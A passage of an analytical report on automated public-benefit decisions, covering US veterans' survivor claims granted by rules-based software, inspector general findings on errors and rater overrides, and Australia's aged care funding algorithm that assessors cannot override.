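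About 18,700 findings remained in force after the 2017 review. Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, reports that the agency was still taking wages from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline, because it regarded their debts as final.

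## US veterans' survivor benefits granted with no person deciding

When a veteran dies of an injury or illness linked to military service, the surviving spouse, children or parents can receive Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly tax-free payment from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). If a claim meets the department's rules, a rules-based system grants it, authorises the payment and sends the family a letter, with no person deciding.

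The system cannot refuse anyone, because it sends staff every claim it cannot grant. Its mistakes therefore differ from those of Robodebt and MiDAS. It can pay people who are not entitled, start an award on the wrong date or leave out part of what is due. Appeals are unlikely to expose these mistakes, as with Dev's overpayment and Ewa's underpayment.

### From a death certificate to a monthly payment

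According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), the system scans documents such as the application and the death certificate and extracts data from them. It then applies rules that VA's pension service wrote and VA's IT office coded. If the claim passes every stage, the system produces a formal decision, an award and a letter. A claim that fails at any stage goes to staff in Philadelphia, where one employee gathers the evidence and another decides.

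One claim that should have gone to staff concerned a veteran who died in 2023. The system treated pulmonary hypertension, which is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, as though it were ordinary high blood pressure (hypertension). The department would have needed a medical opinion to link the two conditions. An employee might also have confused them, but could have asked for that opinion. The system instead took two days to approve payments totaling $22,692, as Nieberg reports in *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* (2026).

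### Nine wrong payments in a sample of 160

The inspectors examined automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024 and estimated that about 8,100 were within the scope of their review. They sampled 80 cases in which hypertension had caused or contributed to the death and 80 in which the death had other causes. They chose to sample hypertension cases separately because early tests had suggested a higher risk of error in them. These cases made up half of the sample but only about 12% of the grants, so the inspectors gave each one less weight in their estimates.

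Nine of the 160 grants led to a wrong payment. The inspectors list four kinds of mistake: the system accepted a cause of death unrelated to military service, failed to verify that the claimant was eligible, set the wrong start date, or left out an allowance for a caregiver's help. Scaling up from these cases gives a best estimate of 418 wrong grants, or about 5%, and $6.7 million in wrong payments. Because the sample contained only nine errors, the 90% confidence interval is wide, from 124 to 713 grants. The inspectors therefore published cautious minimums of 2% of grants and $2.7 million. The dollar figures include underpayments, although Nieberg describes the money as overpayments. The review does not give the total the department paid on these claims, so readers cannot calculate a payment error rate from it.

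The department objected that the inspectors had not explained why they considered hypertension claims more prone to error, or how the two groups compared. The inspectors replied that they had never concluded that, and had drawn extra cases only to test their early suspicion. Their estimates support this reply, because the total of 418 is possible only if five of the nine errors were in the hypertension group and four in the other, which gives error rates of about 6% and 5%.

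The same software handles burial benefits, where it miscalculated payments more often. Inspectors checked 150 automated claims from January 2023 to March 2024 and estimated that 16% had led to underpayments, totaling about $1.9 million, according to MeriTalk. The main cause, as with Ana's outdated exemption, was that the department was slow to update the software (VA Office of Inspector General, *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits*, 2025).

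### What the 98% counts

The inspectors also found a legal or procedural fault in at least 8,000 of the 8,100 survivor grants, which is the basis of WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026). But nearly all the faults were in the documents that recorded or explained the decision. The evidence supported most of the grants, and the best estimate is that about 95% of the payments were correct.

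| Fault | Cases in the sample of 160 | Best estimate for all 8,119 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence as required | 160 | 8,119 |
| Decision lacked the required long explanation | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter did not describe the evidence as required | 145 | 7,166 |
| Letter omitted favourable findings | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal summary sheet in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 |

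Some of these faults hardly matter. The order of items on an internal sheet does not affect anyone's benefit. In March 2025, after seeing the inspectors' findings, the department stopped requiring the long explanations that the software had left out. The change also applied to staff, who had often ignored the requirement.

The omission of favourable findings from the letters is more serious. These findings are facts the department has accepted, for example that the death was connected to military service, and they bind later decision-makers unless there is a clear error. Having such a finding in writing would help a survivor whose case came up again. Instead of stating the findings, the letters typically referred families to a generic attachment about the legal criteria. Their lists of evidence contained entries such as "The application", without the date of receipt, which helps to establish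 when an award should begin.

In its formal response, the department said that its automated decisions met all legal requirements. It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not specify whether they belong in the decision or the letter. This did not address the inspectors' complaint that most families had not received the findings. The department's pension staff had agreed with that complaint in May 2025.

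### One checklist for staff, another for software

In April 2020 an analyst reported that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The pension service closed the report that month without changing anything, reasoning that the letter would mention the application. More than three years later, the list of evidence was still deficient in every decision the inspectors sampled.

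Routine quality checks were unlikely to catch letters that broke the law. When staff decide a claim, reviewers use a checklist that covers the summary of evidence, the research behind the claim and the decision itself. For automated claims they use a different checklist, which covers whether the system extracted data incorrectly, departed from its automation rules or reached a wrong decision because of a defect. It leaves out favourable findings, the explanation and the details of the evidence, so even a conscientious reviewer could pass an unlawful letter.

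The department replied that the two lists would never match, because the one for staff is meant to catch variation between people, and software does not vary in that way. This is a fair reason not to read the same template hundreds of times, but somebody still has to check the template against the law, as Australia's automatic cancellations showed. The inspectors answered that they wanted a list that could detect unlawful decisions and letters, not an identical one.

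They also rechecked 20 automated decisions from September and October 2025, about six months after first briefing the department, and found similar errors. Twenty decisions were enough to show that the faults in the documents persisted, since those faults had affected nearly every case. The sample is much weaker evidence about payments, because if 5% of awards were still wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about a third of the time.

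In July 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General recorded the revision of the checklist as complete, but its recommendation to correct the decisions and letters remained open. The department was moving to a new platform and had set a deadline of 31 October 2026 for the corrections.

### The principle that automation "should not be end-to-end"

*Public Law 117–168* (U.S. Congress, 2022), known as the PACT Act, had addressed this kind of automation. The act, which widened benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances, required the Department of Veterans Affairs to submit a plan for modernising its benefits software and to describe how it would incorporate certain principles. One was that automation "should not be end-to-end or lack intermediation", and another was that employees should continue to decide whether to approve claims and grant benefits.

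A week before the Act became law, the department's lawyers advised that these were aspirations rather than requirements. They pointed to the word "should", and to the fact that the Act calls only for a description of how the department intends to incorporate the principles. They concluded that the department could keep paying certain survivor benefits automatically. The department added that it had been granting some of these benefits automatically from start to finish since 2014, under a process that Congress had written into law.

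The history of the text partly supports the lawyers. An earlier bill, U.S. Congress' *Department of Veterans Affairs Principles of Benefits Automation Act*, presented similar principles as the "sense of Congress", a phrase that expresses an opinion without creating a duty. The Congressional Record (2022) shows that the words "should not be end-to-end" were already in the bill in May 2022.

Even under the lawyers' interpretation, the department had to describe what it was doing with the principles. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *PACT Act 701(b) 5-Year IT Modernization Plan* (2023) describes software that prepares evidence for a claims processor, who has full discretion to accept or change the result. The plan lists Pension Automation, the system that grants survivor claims, on one line of a schedule of systems. The inspectors found that neither the plan nor its 2024 supplement disclosed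 that some claims are granted with no person involved.

They recommended that the department consult its lawyers again on whether the plan complied with the Act, and closed that recommendation in July 2026 too. They did not ask the department to put people back into the process. At a House hearing that year, an official testified that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Disability claims come from living veterans, so the testimony does not cover survivor benefits.

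### How staff compare

Adding a person would slow the process and might not make it more accurate. GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that pending claims for survivor compensation fell from 29,299 in January 2025 to 9,349 in March 2026. The department attributed the fall to how it had prioritised resources, and it is unclear how much automation contributed.

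Staff make costly mistakes with survivor claims as well. The VA Office of Inspector General reviewed previously denied claims that staff reopened under the PACT Act in the first seven months of 2023. Staff generally denied claims correctly, but errors in the ones they granted led to a projected $33.1 million in underpayments. The inspectors blamed unclear guidance and missing updates to the computer systems. Reopened claims may be harder than the ones the software grants, so the sums can't be compared fairly.

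Staff decisions on disability benefits for painful scars have a similar mix of errors to the automated grants. Inspectors estimated that about 38% of 47,300 such decisions contained an error but only 920 led to overpayments, according to Military Times' *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (2026). The department pointed out that just seven of the 130 decisions examined, or 5.4%, had resulted in an improper payment. It then divided the same seven by all 47,300 decisions to get 0.015%, which is right only if none of the unexamined decisions resulted in an improper payment.

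A second person can also sign off on a decision without reviewing it. In 2024 the VA Office of Inspector General received an allegation that a manager in Philadelphia was letting a senior employee "blindly" approve hundreds of disability decisions a day. The office reported its findings in *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025).

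None of these reviews compares similar claims handled both ways, so they leave open whether a person would have caught the nine wrong payments.

### High blood pressure ratings that people decided

In disability claims, the department uses software to gather evidence, and an employee called a rater makes the decision. The department began using the software in December 2021 for veterans who wanted a higher rating for high blood pressure. The rating determines the monthly payment. The software searched medical records for blood pressure readings and prescriptions and put them on a summary sheet for the rater.

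Inspectors reviewed 60 of the first 183 claims for the VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023) and found 16 wrong decisions, or 27%. They attributed the errors mainly to the guidance given to raters, although Fox News reported that the automated system had contributed. A project leader had told raters by email that a single blood pressure reading could be enough, whereas the department's manual required three at a medical examination. Quality staff later reviewed 35 cases that raters had decided on one reading and found that 27 needed correction.

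Officials disagreed about the standard. The department's lawyers saw little legal risk in relying on one reading, but one was not enough according to a later medical opinion. Some of the 27% therefore reflects a policy dispute that raters could not have settled by being more careful.

The inspectors found duplicate, incorrect or missing evidence on 28 of the 60 summary sheets the software produced. One sheet dated a reading to 1902, which was 57 years before the veteran was born, and listed oxygen levels as blood pressure. Another left out one of three readings taken on the same day. The rater seems to have relied on the other two and raised the rating, although only one of the three readings justified an increase. Every sheet carried a warning to check other records, but raters told the inspectors they might still use the sheet alone.

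The department's internal reviewers reviewed 167 of the 183 claims and reported that the summary sheets were 100% accurate. A contractor later checked 37 sheets and found errors on all of them. A project leader suggested that the internal reviewers were not best suited to the job because they lacked expertise in automation. Only three of the 183 decisions had gone through a quality review, which found no errors.

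### The dispute over Automated Decision Support

The department has since extended this approach under the name Automated Decision Support. The tool now also checks whether a claim has enough evidence and, if not, orders a medical examination. It was handling 50,000 claims a month by April 2026, and the department plans to use it on 90% of claims by the end of 2027.

Hogan's (2026) investigation, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, found that recorded errors in collecting evidence rose from about 66,000 in fiscal year 2021, just before the VA introduced the tool, to about 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. Over the same period, the share of decisions that senior reviewers sent back on appeal rose from 23% to 35%.

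The department says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. It attributes the increase to the number of appeals under this procedure, which quadrupled between 2020 and 2026, because it records these errors only when somebody appeals. That could account for much of the increase. If appeals quadrupled and reviewers found errors at the same rate, 66,000 errors would become 264,000. But the growth in appeals does not explain why reviewers sent back a larger share of the decisions, and the department did not address that figure when Hogan's newsroom raised it.

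The larger share has several possible causes besides the tool. Veterans with stronger cases may have become more likely to appeal, or reviewers may have become stricter. Katz (2026), in *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, links inaccurate decisions to the pressure to work faster. A member of Congress said at the hearing FedScoop covered that the department has also lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. The published statistics do not separate human errors from automated ones, so the two trends cannot show whether the tool caused the larger share.

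Still, the department goes too far when it claims there is no evidence. The inspectors had already documented missing readings and at least one rater who apparently relied on an incomplete sheet. In a 2025 appeal, a judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the service records of a veteran whose asthma claim the department had denied without arranging an examination. Employees at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details. These reports show that the tool contributes to some errors, but not how many.

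Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy was close to 94%, the highest in two years. This can be true even if errors on appeal are rising, because the figure comes from scoring each medical condition separately in a sample of claims, most of which may never reach an appeal.

The department could use its own records to test the tool's effect. One regional office began using the tool in December 2021, four were using it by August 2022, and eight by December 2022. Comparing claims for the same conditions at offices with and without the tool, before and after each office adopted it, would help separate its effect from nationwide changes such as the growth in appeals.

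## US veterans' disability ratings: when staff override the calculator

A rater decides each veteran's disability claim with help from calculators and warnings, although software can grant a survivor's claim on its own. The rating runs from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Raters can override much of what the software suggests, whereas assessors in Australia's aged care system cannot change the funding result.

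A rater can misuse this freedom by replacing a correct result (a wrong override) or fail to use it by accepting an incorrect one (a missed override). The main evidence is a review by the VA Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) of the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of the department that pays benefits. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined only overrides that raters had made, so it could find wrong overrides but not missed ones.

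### Two calculators and three warnings

The rating software is rules-based and has two calculators. The evaluation builder produces a diagnostic code and a percentage from the disability details a rater enters. The effective date builder suggests when payments should start, but raters can also enter a start date without using it.

The software also issues warnings. A re-examination warning appears when a rater schedules a new medical examination that the rules probably don't allow, for instance because the veteran is over 55. A pyramiding warning appears when a rater seems to be rating the same disability twice under different codes. A housebound warning prompts the rater to consider an additional benefit when one disability is rated at 100% and others together reach 60%.

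| What the rater overrides | What the rater must record |
|---|---|
| Percentage or diagnostic code | A reason from a list and a written explanation |
| Start date | An override rule and a written explanation |
| Re-examination warning | A reason from a list |
| Pyramiding warning | A written explanation |
| Housebound warning | A reason from a list |

Raters can justify a re-examination by choosing a reason from a list, which takes little thought. One option is that objective evidence clearly indicates the disability is likely to improve, and a rater can select it without naming any evidence. VA OIG's *Veterans Are Still Being Required to Attend Unwarranted Medical Reexaminations* (2023) suggested adding a field for details such as the examiner's name and the date. It found that 53 of 80 re-examinations scheduled by raters were unwarranted, a count not limited to cases where the rater had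 overridden a warning. VBA agreed to require raters to cite evidence, but three years later VA OIG still described only a list.

### What the inspectors found in 244 overrides

The inspectors reviewed a sample of 244 overrides from April to September 2024, representing about 50,800 in total. They checked whether the rules supported each override and whether the rater had given a valid justification.

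| Override | Estimated number | Sampled | Estimated unwarranted | Estimated warranted but poorly justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramiding warning | 25,949 | 61 | 4,679 | 4,679 |
| Re-examination warning | 664 | 137 | 482 | 16 |
| Housebound warning | 11,371 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Percentage or diagnostic code | 12,608 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Start date | 162 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

All the failures were in the first two rows. About 9,900 of those 26,600 overrides (37%) failed, with a 90% confidence interval of 7,200 to 12,500. About 5,200 were unwarranted (3,000 to 7,300), and in the other 4,700 the rater was right to override but did not justify it properly.

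Raters were wrong to dismiss a re-examination warning in 73% of cases. They were wrong to dismiss a pyramiding warning in only 18% of cases, but they did so so often that these cases made up nine in ten of all unwarranted overrides. The pyramiding estimate is based on 11 sampled cases.

The 4,700 poorly justified overrides are a less serious problem, and the standard used to count them is questionable. VBA had never published guidance on what a justification should contain. When the inspectors asked, its Compensation Service, which oversees disability benefits, said a justification should explain how the action "has a correct, acceptable, or reasonable basis". The inspectors then applied this definition to overrides by raters who had never seen it. Still, a poor justification makes it harder for a reviewer to work out why the rater disagreed with the software.

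The three rows of zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the inspectors examined only 46 of the 24,100 overrides those rows represent. If one in ten housebound overrides had been wrong, a random sample of 10 would have contained no errors about 35% of the time. At the same error rate, the sample of 24 overrides of the percentage or code would have contained no errors about 8% of the time.

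VBA's own review of overrides of the evaluation builder calculator, done by its Compensation Service in fiscal year 2025, found only about 64% accurate. If that were the true rate, the inspectors would have had about a 1 in 45,000 chance of drawing 24 correct overrides in a row, so sampling luck cannot explain the gap. VBA may have selected riskier cases, or counted a poor explanation as an error where the inspectors did not. Until someone reconciles the two results, the inspectors' finding that all the calculator overrides were warranted deserves some doubt.

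For re-examination overrides, by contrast, VBA found a higher accuracy rate than the inspectors did. It found about 56% accurate during site visits in fiscal year 2024, while the inspectors' estimate was 25%.

### What the wrong overrides cost

Twelve of the 96 unwarranted overrides in the sample had already led to a total of $60,810 in overpaid benefits and $6,345 in unnecessary examinations. The inspectors describe two examples. In one, a temporary 100% rating should have fallen to 10% after six months, but the rater overrode the warning, scheduled a re-examination for three months later and kept the rating at 100% in the meantime. The veteran was overpaid by about $16,000, and the examination cost about $490. In the other, a rater counted the same foot pain towards two ratings, one for flat feet and one for plantar fasciitis, an inflammation of the sole. This led to an overpayment of about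 $3,700.

FedScoop's *VA OIG* calls the $67,000 a small fraction of the $152.5 billion that disabled veterans received in fiscal year 2024. The comparison is misleading because the $67,200 covers only the inspectors' sample, not all 50,800 overrides. Each sampled pyramiding override represents about 425 in the population, so scaling up the foot pain case alone would give nearly $1.6 million. One case is far too little evidence for such an estimate, but the true cost was probably well above $67,200. The cost may also be higher because 76 of the 96 unwarranted overrides could still affect later payments or lead to unnecessary examinations.

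### How VBA stopped reviewing overrides

VBA used to check overrides. From January 2018, quality teams at its regional offices had to decide whether overrides were warranted, give raters feedback on unwarranted ones and monitor the corrections. The Compensation Service supplied lists of cases but found the process inefficient, because raters had reversed some of the listed overrides before finishing the decision and most overrides were correct. It removed the review procedures from the manual in February 2019, and the quality teams' duty to review overrides ended in July 2020.

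Most overrides were correct, but that was a poor reason to stop checking all of them. The inspectors estimated that about nine in ten were also warranted in 2024, but that most of those involving re-examinations were not. VBA could have checked every re-examination override nationwide by reading about 110 a month.

Quality teams can still review overrides in the software's override review tab, but the tab is hard to use. Staff at one regional office reported more than 15,000 overrides awaiting review, and all four offices the inspectors visited had some dating back to 2017 or 2018. One manager said there was no good way to filter the list, so staff had to go through it page by page. Several quality reviewers had no access to the tab, and Compensation Service staff could not use it to review overrides.

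Managers have a separate summary, the aggregate dashboard, which covers only 90 days at a time and does not show whether anyone has reviewed an override. It also includes overrides that raters later reversed, so a reviewer may open a case and find nothing to check. The inspectors excluded about 5,400 of the 56,100 recorded overrides because they could not match them to a final decision. Regional staff were not using either tool for oversight, and some did not know the tools existed.

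When the reviews stopped, VBA also lost a source of information about the software, since it had designed the override process partly to help improve the software.

VBA accepted all five of the inspectors' recommendations. It aimed to issue guidance on justifications by 31 July 2026. By the end of that year, it aimed to restart quality reviews, with individual feedback to raters, and replace the aggregate dashboard with one that gives real-time national figures. VBA had developed the new dashboard by February 2026 but was still testing it with field offices' needs in mind.

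### Errors that leave no override behind

Better reviews of overrides would still miss any calculator errors that raters accept. Suppose a calculator handles 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. Raters fix 20 of the wrong results and mistakenly override five correct ones. A reviewer who checks all 25 overrides will find that 80% were justified, but will miss the 80 errors that raters accepted.

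Missed overrides may also harm different people. All the benefit errors for which the inspectors calculated a dollar amount were overpayments. But if a rater follows a mistaken pyramiding warning, the veteran may lose a rating they are entitled to, and the software records no override.

A third calculator shows how hard missed overrides are to count. It works out special monthly compensation, an additional payment for severe disabilities such as blindness or the loss of two limbs. Raters must use a calculator for these claims because the rules are difficult. Until October 2024 they could choose between an older stand-alone version and one built into the rating software. VA OIG's *VBA's Special Monthly Compensation Calculator in the Veterans Benefits Management System* (2025) tested both with various combinations of disabilities. The older version was right every time, but the built-in one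 made mistakes with a wide range of disabilities.

In one test, the inspectors entered a veteran with very poor vision in one eye and only light perception in the other. The built-in calculator returned no special compensation, which would have underpaid the veteran by $1,153.65 a month. Errors in other tests ranged from an overpayment of $373.18 a month to an underpayment of $4,170.59.

The inspectors had chosen the combinations by judgement, so their tests do not give an error rate for the calculator. They also could not tell how many real veterans the errors had affected, because a rater might have noticed the error or used the older calculator, and a second reviewer has to sign the higher awards. Someone would have to open each claim folder to find out which calculator the rater had used. Officials did not know when the errors began, because VBA had converted the calculator's rules to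 a new version in 2023 and the old version was no longer available for comparison.

The Veterans Benefits Administration switched off the built-in calculator in October 2024, almost a year after the VA Office of Inspector General received the complaint that led to its review. In October 2025, the inspector general's office marked a plan for further testing as complete, but it had not yet closed its recommendation to correct the known errors.

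Reviewers can sample finished decisions instead of overrides to find errors that staff accepted. Military Times reports that the inspectors sampled decisions on painful scars and found that raters had often rated the same disability under two codes, which is known as pyramiding. It is unclear whether the software had warned those raters about it.

### Wrong start dates

The start date for payments can be harder to determine than the percentage. Payments normally begin when VBA receives the claim or when the veteran first qualifies, whichever is later. If a veteran gives notice of intent to file and completes the claim within a year, the date of the notice can count as the date of the claim. If a new law has widened entitlement, payments can start up to a year before the claim, but not before the law took effect, and only if the veteran has met the conditions continuously since it took effect.

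One veteran filed a claim for a respiratory condition on 23 August 2022, under a rule that had taken effect on 5 August 2021. Medical records showed that the veteran had qualified since the rule took effect, so payments should have started on 23 August 2021. The rater used the claim date instead, and the veteran lost about $3,200.

For *The PACT Act Has Complicated Determining When Veterans’ Benefits Payments Should Take* (2025), VA OIG inspectors reviewed 100 claims related to the PACT Act that VBA had granted in the year after it became law. They found errors in how raters had set the start date in 24 of them, and estimated that about 31,400 of 131,000 claims had such errors (24%, with a 90% confidence interval of 17% to 32%). In four of the 24, the rater had not gathered the evidence needed to tell whether an earlier date was possible. The best estimate of the money paid wrongly is $15.4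 million, but it is based on only seven cases, so the inspectors published a minimum of $6.8 million.

The effective date builder was little help with these claims. It gave wrong dates when a veteran had filed a notice of intent and the law had changed, and for some claims based on toxic exposure. The inspectors saw it make an error during a demonstration by VBA staff. Many raters said they had to edit its results, which meant they already needed to know the right date. An older version, last updated in 2019, was still available in December 2024, and some staff were using it.

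Raters also judged the tool's dates unreliably, partly because of their training. Every quiz question about start dates in the first PACT Act course had the same answer, 10 August 2022, the day the Act became law. A quality reviewer told the inspectors that raters now defaulted to that date. One rater used it for a veteran who claimed for rhinitis in April 2023, although the records contained no sign of the condition before the claim. Raters who defaulted to the date could easily have overridden a correct suggestion from the tool.

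All 12 start date overrides in the 2026 review were correct, but they are weak evidence of how well the tool performs. Raters made only about 162 such overrides in six months, and it is unclear from the count whether they seldom used the tool or seldom rejected its dates. It is also unknown how many of the 31,400 errors began with a date the tool suggested.

VA OIG recorded updates for both faults as complete in August 2025, after the period covered by the override review. VA OIG's *VBA Needs to Improve the Accuracy of Decisions for Total Disability* also recommended requiring raters to use such a tool for veterans whose disabilities prevent them from holding a job. That recommendation was still open in early 2026. Mandatory use could prompt raters to consider earlier dates they would otherwise overlook, but any remaining fault would affect more claims.

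VBA could use its existing quality reviews to measure how often raters fail to override a wrong start date from the tool. Each month, its national quality staff review a random sample of finished claims. In fiscal year 2023, 250 of the 1,010 errors they found involved start dates. The staff would also need to record whether the rater had accepted the tool's date.

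## Australia's aged care algorithm, whose funding result assessors cannot change

To assess an older Australian for help at home, an assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then works out how much funding the person gets. Unlike raters in the US veterans' department, who can overrule their calculators, Australian assessors have not been able to change the result since 1 November 2025, even if they think it is wrong.

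The funding comes from Support at Home, a federal programme that subsidises services such as cleaning, gardening and meals so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

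### From an interview to a funding level

The assessor asks about the person's physical, cognitive and social needs, and can add any of 11 standard clinical tests, such as those for memory or mobility. The algorithm then processes the answers in three steps, according to internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The first step covers what the person can and cannot do, and the second covers how well existing help meets their needs. The third covers "compounding factors", which make the person's care more complex than that of others with the same abilities and help.

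Three hypothetical applicants, Joan, Harold and Rosa, cannot shower or cook alone, so they look identical after the first step. Joan's daughter lives with her and helps with both tasks, while Harold and Rosa live alone, so the second step separates Joan from the other two. Rosa has a complication that makes her care harder to provide, so the third step can place her above Harold.

The third step uses regression equations, formulas that give each factor a weight estimated from data. Once the weights are fixed, the same answers always produce the same level, so the tool is rules-based in use. The national auditor, ANAO, also describes it as rules-based in *Aged care single assessment system*.

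The first two steps are in the Aged Care Rules, which have legal force. The equations are not, as an official noted in an email two weeks before the launch, so nobody could have worked out their own level from the law. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, 11 months after the launch. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the tool's results.

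A second algorithm determines how soon the funding arrives. It puts each person in one of four categories (urgent, high, medium or standard) based on their care needs, living arrangements and other factors, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home* (2025). Assessors cannot change that result either.

### What one level is worth

Support at Home has eight funding levels for ongoing services. In Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, a group of academics put annual funding before the October 2026 rate increase at A$10,731 for level 1 and A$78,106 for level 8. The gap between neighbouring levels averages A$9,625 and ranges from about A$5,300 to A$20,000.

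According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Funding for Support at Home*, 10% of each budget goes to care management rather than services. A person placed one level too low therefore loses between A$4,770 and A$18,000 in services a year. If an hour of help cost A$100, that would be roughly one to three and a half hours a week.

A mistake in the priority category can cost as much. Someone on the lowest level who waits ten months goes without about A$8,900 in funding, unless they qualify for interim payments. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a ten- to eleven-month wait. SBS News reports that John Wilson died in late April 2026, three weeks before his funding came through. He and his wife had spent A$2,000 of their own money on a ramp and a fall monitor.

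Waiting times also depend on how much funding is available, so neither case proves that the algorithm chose the wrong category. But Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said in June 2026 that he was not satisfied with how the tool set priorities (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026)).

### The case for removing the override

The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing was told the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget to remove the override. Officials were still settling the guidance for assessors in the weeks before the launch. In an example from their talking points, the tool recommends level 5 for a person and the assessor must accept it.

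Assessors still have an override button, which they can use to recommend a nursing home or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, but they must give a reason. The software does not stop them from using it to move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing interprets the law as forbidding this. The department said it would monitor how assessors used the button.

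The main argument for the change is consistency. Rae said in March 2026 that the rules "have to be the same for everyone" if the system is to be fair (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive*, 2026). He has also argued that the previous system misallocated A$4 billion, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The department adds that funding is limited.

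If assessors could override the algorithm, one might often add a funding level while another never did. Two people with the same needs could then receive funding that differs by nearly A$10,000 a year, depending on who assessed them. When the budget is fixed, raising one person's funding may also make someone else wait longer.

A consistent result can still be wrong. Suppose two people give identical answers, but one needs level 3 and the other needs level 5 because of something the tool does not cover. The algorithm gives both of them level 4. Both results are wrong, and an assessor who had met both people might have corrected them.

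Even without the override, assessors' results can differ considerably, because they still choose which clinical tests to use and how to record the answers the algorithm relies on. The academics point out that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound. If every test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right only 57% of the time. That exaggerates the problem, since few people need all 11 tests and many errors would be too small to change the level.

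An assessor who cannot change the funding level may also be tempted to change an answer to alter the result. There is no public evidence of how often this happens. It would be hard to detect, whereas an override leaves a record and a reason that someone can check.

It is unclear whether assessors would improve on the algorithm. US inspectors estimated that about nine in ten overrides by the veterans' raters were warranted, but no comparable figure is available for Australian assessors. If the department kept records of overrides from before November 2025, it could ask independent clinicians to review a sample.

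### Objections from assessors, advocates and a designer

Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. Assessors had expected to apply their clinical judgement to its results, according to HelloCare (2026). Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, who sits on a panel that advises the government on aged care, likened the system to Robodebt. The two systems are alike in their lack of human judgement but less alike in law, because Robodebt's income averaging broke the rules on benefits, whereas the department says the aged care rules require assessors to follow the algorithm.

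At the Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the tool. Rae responds to such criticism by saying that two people take part in every case, the assessor who does the interview and a delegate who signs off on the result. The delegate can ask for a correction if the assessment contains an error. But if the answers are accurate and the level still looks wrong, the delegate cannot approve a different one, so the sign-off adds little protection against a fault in the algorithm.

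In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Human Rights Commissioner and the Age Discrimination Commissioner called for human oversight, transparency and accessible reviews. The Inspector-General of Aged Care has also criticised the automated approach, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*.

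### What the trials tested

Critics, citing evidence given to the Senate, say the government never trialled the algorithm before launch. The department points to 22,000 trial assessments in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25, which it used to adjust the funding algorithm. Both accounts can be true, since the Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, so they did not test the final version, which assessors cannot override.

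The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the 2023 trial data for the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. It mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024-25 without directly determining funding. It advised running such a system for a period without affecting anyone's funding. The review did not examine the modelling, and its scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to work without a human decision-maker.

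The reviewers also found that assessors rarely used some of the clinical tests. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, took each of the tests for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression. This was probably because most participants did not need them, but it left much less data on those who did. Assessors seldom used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

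A larger limitation is in the data used to build the algorithm. The academics say the best way to develop such a tool is to record what care people with different needs receive and then find out how well that care works. They found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts had looked at assessment answers and scored how much support each person would need. An algorithm built this way can reproduce the experts' typical judgement very accurately and still be wrong wherever the experts were wrong.

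### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026 and concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Anderson wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. This challenges the government's main argument, which is that the system is consistent.

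Some of the criticism concerned secrecy. The department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on opening up and auditing automated decisions. Anderson said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Experts can check regression equations, as the official suggested, but only if they have access to them.

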